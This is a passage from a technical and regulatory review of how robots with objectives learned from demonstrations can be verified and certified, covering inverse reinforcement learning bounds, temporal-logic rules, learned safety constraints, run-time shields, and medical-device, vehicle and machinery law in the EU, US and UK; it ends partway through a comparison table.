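Eleven people then taught simulated robots, with a threshold of 0.3. In the driving task, the new method needed demonstrations in 25 per cent of the possible states, compared with 69 and 60 per cent for the simpler rules. Participants rated its policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the two tasks, 8 and 14 per cent of participants' demonstrations were not the best choice under the reward they were meant to teach. In simulation, the method wrongly classed the robot as ready less than 5 per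 cent of the time, as long as fewer than about 20 per cent of demonstrations were flawed.

A threshold of 0.3 is far too lenient for a care robot. Suppose a feeding arm is scored only on spills, and it spills every spoonful when it moves at random and none under the best policy. A regret threshold of 0.3 would then allow it to spill 30 per cent of spoonfuls, and the strictest threshold in the study would still allow 10 per cent.

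For robots that already have a safe default policy, Trinh and colleagues also propose stopping when the learned policy beats the default by a set percentage. As printed, their formula divides the improvement by the default policy's total. If the default scores −10 and the learned policy −5, the formula gives −50 per cent, although the learned policy is better. An engineer would have to correct the formula before using it with a reward that consists mostly of penalties.

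The software can also choose which demonstrations to request. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that requests them where they should reduce the bound most. When Trinh and colleagues added this to their method, the robot needed demonstrations in about 13 per cent fewer states. Merker and colleagues' robot tells people which feature it is uncertain about and lets them choose the situation to demonstrate, which may make it easier to help.

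### Confident and wrong

The bound covers uncertainty about the weights but not about the list of features. In the tea example, if the features are only travel time and rug crossings, every sampled reward leaves out the dog. More demonstrations narrow the spread of the samples and bring the bound towards zero, but the robot may still drive at the dog in another flat.

The exam has the same weakness. Brown and colleagues reply that a neural network can supply the features, that robots can learn to detect when their features don't explain a person's behaviour, and that an exam based on roughly the right features is still useful. Using a neural network lets more kinds of robot take the exam, but it doesn't strengthen the proof. For example, an exam on the six weights in DriveIRL's final score would prove alignment only for people whose values are also a weighted sum of the network's six numbers,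 and no passenger could confirm that theirs are.

Both methods also require predicting what happens after each action, because the program has to work out the best policy and the robot's expected total reward for every sampled reward function. That is quick on a small grid, but no simulator of a patient with sepsis is reliable enough, and estimating the totals from hospital records would bring back the problems of off-policy evaluation.

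Learning from comparisons takes less computation because the probability of choosing one trajectory over another depends only on their total rewards. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) describes one such method, Bayesian REX, which Brown and colleagues published in 2020. Bayesian REX learns a distribution over rewards from ranked demonstrations and gives confidence intervals for a policy's performance, though these intervals still depend on the features.

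### Average loss and rare injury

Even with the right features and a perfect model of the world, a robot with a low bound on its average loss can still have rare accidents. If a crash loses 100 points and the robot does everything else perfectly, an average loss of 0.5 points per journey is equivalent to one crash in 200 journeys. The "95 per cent" in the bound refers to uncertainty about what the person wants, not to the share of journeys that end safely.

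Demonstrations also contain little information about rare events. A formula from Lazzati and Metelli shows how many are needed to see every state the expert ever visits at least once. The chance of missing any of them is at most

number of states × (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of demonstrations and p is the chance that a single demonstration includes the rarest state. With 1,000 states and p = 1/1,000, getting this below 5 per cent takes about 9,900 demonstrations. Brown and Niekum needed so few because eight terrain types described every square in their grids, so the program could learn about one square from another. A hazard with a feature of its own, such as a patient's oxygen tube on the floor, gets no such help.

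Several recent extensions address parts of this problem:

- *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* learns from videos of people a separate estimate of risk for each part of a scene, based on the places they avoid and the detours they make. A planner can then treat a dangerous spot differently from a slow route. The estimate still relies on people having avoided the danger in view of the camera.
- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) deals with demonstrators who all fall short of the best behaviour. It sets a condition that the demonstrators must meet for each reward that would misjudge the best behaviour by more than a chosen amount. If some demonstrator can meet the condition for each such reward, then a finite group can meet it for all of them. The proof doesn't say how large the group must be.
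- *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) replaces the single true reward with a population of requirements, each with its own measure of loss, its own situations and its own threshold. Its guarantees cover requirements from this population that the developers did not test.

The approach in *Alignment via Generalization* is the closest to a safety case, because doing well on a requirement about speed can't make up for failing one about force on a patient's neck. As with the 59 exoskeleton wearers, if a finished system met 59 requirements drawn at random, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets at least 95 per cent of all the requirements in the population. The ones it fails could still include the limit on force. The guarantee also doesn't establish that the population reflects what people want. If nobody wrote a requirement about a spoon behind the head, for example, no sample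 will contain one.

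## Objectives learned as logical rules that software can check

A behaviour either satisfies a logical rule or violates it, whereas a weighted reward lets a robot trade one goal off against another. If engineers have a model of how the robot and its surroundings can behave, software can check the rule against every behaviour in the model, including rare ones that testing might miss.

### Two rules and a model checker

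Temporal logic adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (→). G means always, F means eventually and X means at the next step. An engineer might write two rules for a delivery robot like this:

- **Never enter the crossing while a person is on it:** G(person → not crossing)
- **After picking up the cup, deliver it:** G(cup → F delivered)

A model checker needs such a rule and a model of the robot, which lists the possible states, the moves between them and the symbols that are true in each state. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that the checker explores every possible execution of the model and either confirms the rule or returns a counterexample. UPPAAL, the program that searched driving rewards for faults, works this way.

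Suppose the robot can be before, on or past the crossing, and a person can be on the crossing or not, which makes six states. The checker would find a violation of the crossing rule in which the robot drives onto an empty crossing and a person then steps onto it. The formula is stricter than the English sentence, because the robot did not enter while anyone was there. The engineer could replace the formula with G((person and not crossing) → X not crossing), which only requires a robot that is off an occupied crossing to stay off at the next step.

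The cup rule also fails if a person in the model can stand on the crossing forever, because the robot then waits forever. To prove the rule, the engineer has to assume that people eventually leave. The rule also sets no deadline, so a delivery after any delay satisfies it. Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and time limits, so it can require delivery within 300 seconds. Yet a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies all these rules, because it never enters the crossing or picks up a cup.

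Models also grow quickly. One robot and two people on a floor of 1,000 squares can be arranged in a billion combinations of positions. Manganaris and colleagues think it is usually unrealistic to assume that a discrete model represents the environment faithfully.

### Learning the task and imposing the safety rules

In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn a task from demonstrations as a probabilistic automaton, a small diagram whose states record how far the task has progressed. Each arrow between states has a symbol, such as "shipwreck", and a probability.

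One of their tasks sends an underwater vehicle to a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order. A reward that depends only on the vehicle's position can't reflect whether it has already visited the wreck, but the automaton has a separate state for having done so. In one example, the sequence "nothing, shipwreck, nothing, fish" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0192. The program treats more probable sequences as more preferred. But each extra step through empty water multiplies the probability by 0.8, so ten extra steps reduce it by about 90 per cent. The measure therefore depends on the length of the trip as well as the demonstrator's preferences.

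The learning program starts with a tree containing every demonstration and merges states from which the demonstrations continue in similar ways. Merging lets the automaton accept sequences that nobody demonstrated, but it can also erase a rule. In a grid with water, lava, carpets and charging stations, a robot that gets wet has to dry off on a carpet before it charges. With cautious merging, the program learned this rule from five demonstrations, but it also learned that the robot must go straight from the carpet to the charger, because the robot happened to do so in every demonstration with a carpet. With a merging parameter ten times as high, the automaton required only that the robot reach a charger, wet or dry. Watanabe and colleagues describe the choice of this parameter as an open problem.

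They address it with safety rules that engineers write by hand. In the grid, the robot must never enter lava, and after entering water it must not charge until it has visited a carpet or spent ten steps drying. The program merges two states only if they have the same status under these rules, so it can't merge "wet" with "dry". With this restriction, it learned a small automaton that kept the drying rule even with the high parameter. Deleting forbidden sequences after learning is also safe, but it distorts the remaining probabilities, with an average error of 0.00165 compared with 0.00007 for restricted merging.

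Watanabe and colleagues prove that the resulting automaton never accepts a sequence that violates the hand-written rules. For restricted merging, the proof assumes that no demonstration violates them. The demonstrations supply the task and the preferences, but the safety requirements come entirely from the engineers, so an assessor can review them without relying on the learned part.

### A controller that plans for the worst case

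The next step is to build a controller that completes the learned task whatever the environment does. Watanabe and colleagues treat this as a game in which the robot and its environment take turns. Software works backwards from the end of the task and calculates, for each situation, the worst-case total of the robot's effort and its departure from the demonstrator's preferences.

For example, suppose the environment can choose between two situations. In the first, the robot can guarantee costs of at most 5 for effort and 5 for preference. In the second, it can guarantee at most 1 for effort and 10 for preference, or the reverse. Before the environment chooses, the robot can therefore guarantee either at most 5 for effort and 10 for preference, or at most 10 for effort and 5 for preference, and a person decides which is better. If the environment can block the task forever, the software finds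 no strategy that guarantees success.

In one test, a robot arm learned to build an arch from nine demonstrations, including one that took three times as many actions as the best. The learned automaton had four states, and the arm built the arch in the preferred way. In another test, a robot made cocktails while a person borrowed its bottles. The software produced strategies that balanced travel distance and preference differently, and both strategies stayed within their calculated limits when the person interfered. In a simulation with moving fish, all 1,000 runs against randomly chosen movements completed the task.

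The guarantee in the cocktail test holds only if the person never takes a bottle the robot is holding, never borrows the same bottle twice, and returns each bottle within two robot actions. Even with these limits, the model had 31,765 states, and calculating the possible guarantees took more than eight minutes on a laptop. A kitchen with several people and no such limits would be much harder to model.

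The formula printed for the cocktail test also doesn't match the English rule, which is that the robot must never pour liquor 2 before liquors 0 and 1. The formula, G(liquor 2 → X(not liquor 0 and not liquor 1)), restricts only the step immediately after liquor 2, so a robot could pour liquor 2, wait one step and then pour the others without violating it. Adding a second "always", so that X becomes X G, would fix this. The robot poured in the right order in the reported tests, but a proof based on the printed formula would not guarantee that order.

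### Learning which behaviour to avoid

Engineers can't always write the safety rules, so some methods also learn these from demonstrations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, which learns from people who have different goals but respect the same limits. For example, one driver may be turning left and another right, while both keep a safe distance.

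Suppose one driver averages 4 seconds per trip close to other cars and no hard brakes, while another averages no time close to other cars and 6 hard brakes. Both are within some unknown limit on a weighted sum of the two numbers. A policy that averages 2 seconds and 3 hard brakes must also be within the limit, because its weighted sum is halfway between theirs. A policy that averages 4 seconds and 6 hard brakes might not be. CoCoRL allows only policies whose averages are a mixture of the demonstrators' averages, all calculated with less weight on later moments. Lindner and colleagues prove that every such policy is safe, and that no larger set can be guaranteed safe from the same demonstrations.

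The proof requires every demonstrator to be safe, the costs to be weighted sums of known features, and the averages to be exact. "Safe" means only that the expected cost stays below a limit. For example, a policy that spends 20 seconds close to other cars on one trip in ten and none on the rest averages 2 seconds per trip.

Estimating the averages from recordings weakens the guarantee and takes a lot of data. With 10 features, 3 limits, 20 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formula requires about 35,000 recorded trips from each demonstrator. That gives 95 per cent confidence that no cost exceeds its limit by more than 0.1, on a scale where the highest possible total is 10.

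CoCoRL has an advantage over a learned reward when the dynamics change, because its limits apply to the features. The limits remain valid in a new environment if the true costs stay the same and engineers can work out the policy's average feature values there. In a simulated junction, Lindner and colleagues learned limits among defensive drivers and tested them among aggressive ones. Every policy found within the limits was safe, while policies from IRL often broke speed and distance limits. When the program found no acceptable policy, it used a controller that kept the car still before the junction, which is safe there but might not be in moving traffic.

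In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) produce rules that are easier to read. Their tree draws boxes around the situations that experts visited, and a program converts everything outside the boxes into a logical formula. During training, each violation carries a penalty of 1 point. Unlike the tree-shaped rewards described earlier, these trees describe only what to avoid.

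Baert and colleagues base their approach on CoCoRL's theorem and wrongly say that a union of boxes is convex, meaning that a mixture of any two points inside it also lies inside it. In their own navigation example, two boxes form an L, and the point halfway between the allowed positions (0.1, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.9) is (0.4, 0.6), which is in the forbidden area. CoCoRL's guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the method has no guarantee of its own for the trained policy. Its robots still incurred safety costs in simulation. For one robot that pushed a box, the cost was 26.2 with rules learned from the same task and 54.5 with rules learned from a different task.

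The rules learned from German motorway traffic show why people should read learned rules. They require a speed of at least 20.67 m/s (74 km/h), so a car that slows down for a traffic jam violates them. The general minimum distance to the car ahead is 18.83 m at any speed, which a car travelling at the highest permitted speed, 47.47 m/s, would cover in 0.4 seconds. Baert and colleagues themselves question another rule, which pushes the car towards the left lane. Training with these rules reduced collisions in simulation, but a policy that followed them perfectly could still drive dangerously.

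### Scoring a system from its recorded behaviour

Rules can also help assess a system whose code and reward are secret. *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators write rules in signal temporal logic and check recorded runs against them. A run's score is positive if it satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it, and the size of the score measures by how much. The developers use the results to change the system.

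Sanano and colleagues tested this on a car in the video game Mario Kart and on a small wheeled robot, both trained with hand-written rewards. After checking 100 runs of each, they changed the rewards and retrained. For the game, they increased the penalty for leaving the track, added one for speeding and reduced the pressure to finish quickly. The published satisfaction rates correspond to these violation rates:

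| Rule | Runs that violated it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Game:** stay below the speed limit | 70% | 17% |
| **Game:** return to the track within 60 steps | 92% | 1% |
| **Game:** finish a lap within 1,100 steps | 14% | 0% |
| **Robot:** end a sharp turn within 50 steps | 91% | 64% |
| **Robot:** reach the goal within 800 steps | 82% | 46% |
| **Robot:** move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 55% | 33% |

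The improvement is large, but for three of the six rules the worst violation was as severe as before. One of these was the rule about returning to the track, though only one run in 100 still violated it. The robot also turned more often in a physical test than it had in simulation.

Sanano and colleagues warn that the method may not suit rules about events that rarely or never occur in the recordings. If someone is on a crossing in one run out of 1,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that a set of 100 runs includes no one on a crossing. All 100 would then satisfy the crossing rule without testing it. Regulators would need to report how many runs tested each rule, as well as how many satisfied it.

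### What a proof covers

A proof about a robot applies to the model and its symbols. In the crossing rule, "person" means that the perception software has detected a person. Suppose the crossing is occupied 20 times a day when the robot reaches it. If the software misses one person in 1,000, the robot will drive onto an occupied crossing about once every 50 days, and its software will not register any violation of the rule. A safety case therefore needs evidence about the detector as well as the proof. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods that allow for uncertain symbols, but these still need a realistic estimate of how often the symbols are wrong.

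Someone also has to decide what the symbols should include. A detector may work well on pedestrians but fail to classify someone in a wheelchair as a person. Even with a perfect detector, the cup rule does not cover spilling hot tea on the way. Finding either problem requires validation with the people who will use the crossing or be served the tea.

### Checking assumptions at run time

One reply is that a robot can check its assumptions while it operates. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for shields, which override a learned controller whenever they can't prove its chosen action safe. A shield does the same job as the safety filter in DriveIRL, but the shield's limits can change as the system takes measurements.

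In their example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the track. It may accelerate only if it could do so until the next decision and still brake in time. The train's response to its controls is uncertain, so the actual acceleration is

θ × commanded acceleration + φ

where θ and φ are unknown. Experts prove once, before the train runs, that the shield is safe for any correct bounds on θ and φ. During operation, the software estimates these bounds from noisy measurements and puts them into the proved formula.

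Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s, decides once a second, and can command 0.5 m/s² of acceleration or 1 m/s² of braking:

| Known about θ and φ | Braking the shield can rely on | Distance needed before full acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| θ between 0.7 and 1.3, φ at most 0.1 | 0.6 m/s² | 379 m |
| θ between 0.95 and 1.05, φ at most 0.02 | 0.93 m/s² | 247 m |

Better measurements let the train accelerate 132 m closer to its stopping point without a new proof. The guarantee is probabilistic, because a run of unlucky measurements can produce wrong bounds.

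This handles uncertainty about θ and φ well, but the form of the equation and the size of the measurement noise remain assumptions. The software also replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one. If the train measures its brakes on dry rails and then reaches wet ones, θ may fall below the bound while the shield keeps using that bound. Feng and colleagues can handle some changes, such as a varying slope, by loosening the bound as the train moves, but engineers then have to know in advance how quickly the slope can change.

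Run-time checks work best when the system can measure the result of its own actions. A train can measure how well it brakes every time it brakes, but if a robot fails to detect a person on a crossing, the error can't be corrected unless another sensor detects them. DriveIRL's filter has a similar problem, because ordinary traffic provides little evidence of how hard the car ahead could brake in an emergency.

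The system also needs a safe response when an assumption fails. The cocktail robot could detect that a person has borrowed the same bottle twice, but its strategy doesn't cover that situation, and Watanabe and colleagues leave recovery from unmodelled human actions to future work. Stopping, which is usually an option for a train, isn't always safe for an infusion pump.

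## What the law asks of medical devices, automated vehicles and care robots

Before a product with a learned objective goes on sale, either an authority must accept the evidence for it or the manufacturer must sign a declaration and be accountable for it afterwards. No law in these three sectors deals specifically with learned rewards. Which law applies depends largely on what the manufacturer sells the product for. In the European Union, the same hip exoskeleton is a machine if sold to hikers and a medical device if sold to people recovering from a stroke.

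The rules also differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations are binding. Official guidance describes what an authority expects, but manufacturers may comply with the law in other ways. Standards from bodies such as ISO are voluntary, although EU authorities presume that a product following a "harmonised" standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers.

### Medical devices in the United States

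Most medical devices that pose more than a low risk need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. The manufacturer of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Powered exoskeletons for people with weak or paralysed legs are in this group. A pump that set vasopressor doses itself would probably need its own clinical evidence.

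Some software that only advises doctors is exempt from medical device regulation under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This gives developers a legal reason to make advice understandable, but a simple reward isn't enough to do that. The AI Clinician's survival reward alone doesn't explain why it suggests a particular dose, and a doctor treating septic shock has little time to review the suggestion.

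A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission, which also poses a problem for devices that relearn their objective after sale. Since 2022, federal law has let manufacturers describe such changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding, but an authorised plan sets binding limits on what the manufacturer may change.

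A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. The manufacturer should also state whether software or a person makes each change, and whether every device changes in the same way. For a hip exoskeleton that relearns its wearer's preferences, a plan might look like this:

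| Part | What the manufacturer commits to |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | The software may learn new weights for the six torque settings once a month, separately for each wearer. Peak torque stays between 5 and 8 Nm. The list of settings and the learning method don't change. |
| Method | The wearer makes 12 comparisons, then compares the new setting with a standard one six times without knowing which is which. The device adopts the new setting only if the wearer prefers it every time. Otherwise it keeps the old one. |
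| Impact | The manufacturer assesses falls, skin damage and loss of useful muscle work across the whole permitted range. It also states which signs of harm, such as two stumbles in a week, return the device to the standard setting. |

The FDA would then approve a procedure for changing the reward rather than each wearer's reward, so the numbers in the procedure need checking. A setting no better than the standard has only a 1 in 64 chance of passing six comparisons, but over 12 monthly attempts the chance that at least one such setting passes is 17 per cent.

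Requiring ten comparisons would cut that to about 1 per cent, but it would also reject more real improvements. If the new setting is better by two points on the Bradley–Terry scale, the wearer chooses it in 88 per cent of comparisons. It would then win six in a row 47 per cent of the time and ten in a row 28 per cent of the time. As long as every permitted setting is safe, a wrongly accepted one makes the wearer somewhat less comfortable, so six comparisons may be enough.

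This plan would not cover some changes, such as raising the limit to 10 Nm or replacing comfort with a therapeutic goal. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

A similar plan would be much harder to write for a sepsis program that relearns its reward from hospital records. The exoskeleton's wearer can test a new setting in minutes, but each update to the sepsis program would need either a new trial or off-policy evaluation, whose estimates can be badly wrong.

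The FDA published its broader advice on AI-enabled devices as a draft in January 2025. It covers devices from design to monitoring after sale, and recommends that manufacturers describe each model's inputs, outputs and architecture and, where appropriate, the loss function used in training. For a learned reward, the loss function shows how the program fitted the reward to people's answers, but not what the reward ended up favouring. For example, an assessor who saw only the Bradley–Terry loss for the simulated feeding arm would have had no warning about the spoon behind the head.

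### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is binding and already applies. Software that informs treatment decisions is in the highest risk class, class III, if a wrong decision could cause death. Closed-loop systems that measure a patient and decide the treatment are in the same class. The AI Clinician and an automatic vasopressor pump would therefore need clinical evidence and a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The regulation sets detailed requirements for risk management and software, but does not require a separate statement of what the software optimises.

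The AI Act adds such a requirement. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the AI is itself the device or a safety component of it, and the device needs an outside assessment. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the manufacturer of such a system has these duties, among others:

- **Risk management (Article 9):** The manufacturer identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them, and tests the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. A team that picked its measure of success after seeing the trained policy would not comply.
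- **Documentation (Article 11):** A technical file must give the assessor enough information to judge whether the system complies.
- **Transparency (Article 13):** The instructions must let a hospital interpret the output and must describe known limits, such as patient groups that were rare in the data.
- **Human oversight (Article 14):** Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state. For a vasopressor pump, that can't simply mean stopping the infusion.

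The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the manufacturer's technical file, which include the system's objective ("what the system is designed to optimise for"), the relevance of the different parameters and any trade-offs made to comply with the Act.

This wording covers what the designers intended and may miss what the learned reward favours. The makers of the faulty feeding arm could have truthfully written that they designed it to bring food to the mouth without spilling, whatever the learned reward favoured. To make the wording useful, an assessor would have to request evidence of whether the reward matches the intention, such as its scores for spills, excessive force and a misplaced spoon.

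The Act also has a counterpart to the American change control plan. If a system continues to learn, changes that the manufacturer described in the technical file before the first assessment don't require another assessment. The exoskeleton plan above could be a starting point for both regimes, although EU device law has its own rules on changes and the FDA's decision would not bind a notified body.

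### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. One reason the legislators gave for the delay was that technical standards were late.

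The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the Act's first annex, which lists products that the Act regulates almost entirely through their own sector's law. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so their makers have to comply with both the Act and medical device law. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, welcomed the change for machinery in *AI omnibus* (2026) but complained that medical technology had been left out.

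The European Commission may still limit the AI Act's duties for device makers where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify those areas by 2 August 2027. A company designing an infusion pump in late 2026 therefore knows when the duties begin but not exactly which of them will remain. The device regulation has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's line about what a system optimises, so it would be a real loss if the Commission treated the two technical files as interchangeable.

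The European Parliament and Council also revised the definition of a safety component to cover AI whose failure would endanger someone and exclude AI used solely for convenience or performance, with no bearing on safety. An exoskeleton's preference learner could fit either description. If fixed limits restrict it to settings that are safe for its wearer, a failure only reduces comfort, and the manufacturer can reasonably argue that it isn't a safety component. If the limits are too wide for a wearer with fragile bones, the same learner can cause an injury. How well the limits are set may therefore decide whether the learner has to meet the AI Act's duties.

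A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Nobody has yet settled whether a reward that changes for each wearer is part of the design.

### Road vehicles: a driving standard and a safety case

A United Nations forum approved the first worldwide rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, and they are nearly in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. One of the two texts is a regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation that countries with different systems, including the United States, can adopt into their own law.

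The type-approval regulation, No. 185, was still a draft in October 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months. If adopted, it would enter into force at about the end of January 2027. Autonomous Vehicle International reported a wait of about a month, which conflicts with the notice.

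Manufacturers will need a safety case and a safety management system (the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks). According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), they must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Autonomous Vehicle International describes the standards as outcome-focused, so an approval authority will mainly assess how the car drives. Auditors of the management system could still discover the objective, even if it doesn't run in the car, as with Waymo's learned Critic.

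The motoring federation FIA supports the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

Great Britain regulates self-driving vehicles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into operation in the second half of 2027. A minister must authorise each type of vehicle, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The minister must also publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard applies to the driving, regardless of how the software reaches its decisions. But the Act makes it an offence for the responsible company to withhold certain safety information, so a company that knew its learned score favoured dangerous plans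 would take a legal risk by not disclosing it.

It is hard to show through test drives alone that a car meets the British standard. Suppose a careful and competent driver has 315 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers in their fifties. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car does better, its maker would need about 950,000 miles without such a crash, whereas the test of TreeIRL covered 268 miles.

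The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate vehicles already on the road and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. States decide whether and on what terms driverless cars may operate. An American developer may therefore never have to explain its planner's objective to a federal official unless something goes wrong.

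Three voluntary standards help developers to organise the evidence:

- **UL 4600** lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address and leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.
- **ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, because the design is inadequate for some situation. A learned score that ranks a dangerous plan first is such a hazard.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to train them.

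### A learned score inside a safety case

In a safety case, the learned score would be one component with limited responsibilities, each supported by its own evidence. For the version of the Las Vegas planner with a safety filter, the argument could include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car can follow only plans that the filter has passed | Inspection and tests of the code that connects the filter to the score |
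| The filter's assumptions suit these roads | Measurements of how hard other drivers brake, and of errors in detecting them |
| The score does not favour the more dangerous of the remaining plans | Pairs of plans that differ in one hazard, and simulated driving in difficult scenes |
| The car stays within the situations covered by training | Limits on where and how it drives, for example no lane changes |
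| A retrained score still meets these claims | The same tests, repeated before each release |

The case also has to set how reliable the score and the filter must each be. Suppose the score prefers a dangerous plan once every 100 miles and the filter misses one in 1,000 of those plans. If these failures are independent, the car follows a dangerous plan about once every 100,000 miles. To reach a target of once in a million miles, the developer can cut either part's failure rate to a tenth.

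However, the score and the filter may not fail independently, because both rely on the same perception software. If that software misses a cyclist, a dangerous plan may score highest for the same reason that it passes the filter. In the worst case, the filter catches none of the dangerous plans that score highest. Multiplying the two figures in the safety case would require separate evidence about such shared failures.

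TreeIRL had no separate filter in the road tests, so its developer would have to support much stronger claims about the score itself. A readable list of inputs would help support the claim about coverage but do little for the claim that the car can follow only approved plans, because that claim depends on ordinary code.

### Care robots and the Machinery Regulation

EU law generally treats a robot that helps people at home as a machine if it has no medical purpose. If the maker sells the robot to treat an illness or compensate for a disability, it is probably a medical device and must also meet any relevant machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical device rules. A feeding arm for disabled people may therefore fall under both sets of rules.

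The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. For most machines, manufacturers assess their own products and sign a declaration. European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories for which an outside body must take part in the assessment. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For the second, the outside body examines only the learning system.

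These categories cover learned protection better than learned motivation. Consider two feeding arms:

- In the first, a learned reward chooses the spoon's path, and a few lines of ordinary code stop the arm if the spoon goes more than 3 cm past the lips. The safety function involves no machine learning, so these categories don't apply, and the manufacturer could assess the arm itself unless another rule requires outside review.
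- In the second, engineers write the path by hand, and a network that keeps learning decides when to stop the arm because the person is about to move. An outside body has to assess the network.

The rule makes sense if the hand-written stop is reliable, because the stop then contains whatever behaviour the reward produces. But the rule leaves the manufacturer to judge the learned reward in the first arm, including hazards that the stop doesn't address, such as spilled hot soup.

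The meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation doesn't define, is also disputed. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that a model counts even if its maker freezes it before sale, because it evolved during training. On this view, most machine learning with a safety function would need outside assessment. But other parts of the regulation refer to a machine's "learning phase" and to foreseeable evolution after it goes on the market, which suggests that the term is meant for machines that change in use. An exoskeleton that retunes itself every month would count as self-evolving on either reading, but it would fall into these categories only if its learner ensured a safety function.

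Whoever does the assessment, the European Parliament and Council set several requirements that bear on a learned objective:

- The risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably develop as the machine's behaviour evolves.
- Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
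- Where software ensures a safety function in such a machine, the machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

The second and third requirements closely match the exoskeletons' fixed limits. The last requirement is the closest to a right to an explanation, but it concerns planned actions. A robot could meet it by announcing "I'm waiting because you are turning your head" without revealing its reward function. A readable reward function might help engineers produce such explanations, but they would also have to check that each one matches what the planner did.

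National authorities can request the source code or programming logic of safety-related software when they need it to check compliance. This works well for a reward written as a small tree or as program code. For a neural network, the source code may show only the architecture and training method, while the learned numbers that determine the reward are in a separate file. The regulation defines source code as something people can understand, so it is doubtful that this file counts as source code.

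The Omnibus requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, reflecting the AI Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, the Regulation's existing requirements will apply without them. It is unclear whether the AI Act's duty to state what a system optimises will carry over. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission power to amend the annex that contains the safety requirements, but a different annex lists what a machine's technical file must contain.

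For personal care robots, the main voluntary standard is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers mobile servants, devices such as exoskeletons that assist movement, and machines that carry people. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the approval phase as a final draft by June 2026. It also covers service robots in commercial use and addresses physical contact between robots and people, but it excludes medical robots. BSI, the British standards body, says the market has grown and split into many types of robot, each with its own hazards. According to iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2024), an earlier draft of the replacement had no requirements for transporting people.

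Limits on force and speed remain useful whatever the robot has learned. An engineer could use the standard to decide how hard a feeding arm may press against someone's face, but it would not help much in judging whether the arm's reward gives enough weight to a person's wish to eat slowly.

### Should certifiers examine the objective?

The rules differ a good deal in how much they let an assessor find out:

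| Rule | Status in October 2026 | How an assessor could learn about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Guidance, but each authorised plan sets binding limits | The plan describes how the learned reward may change |
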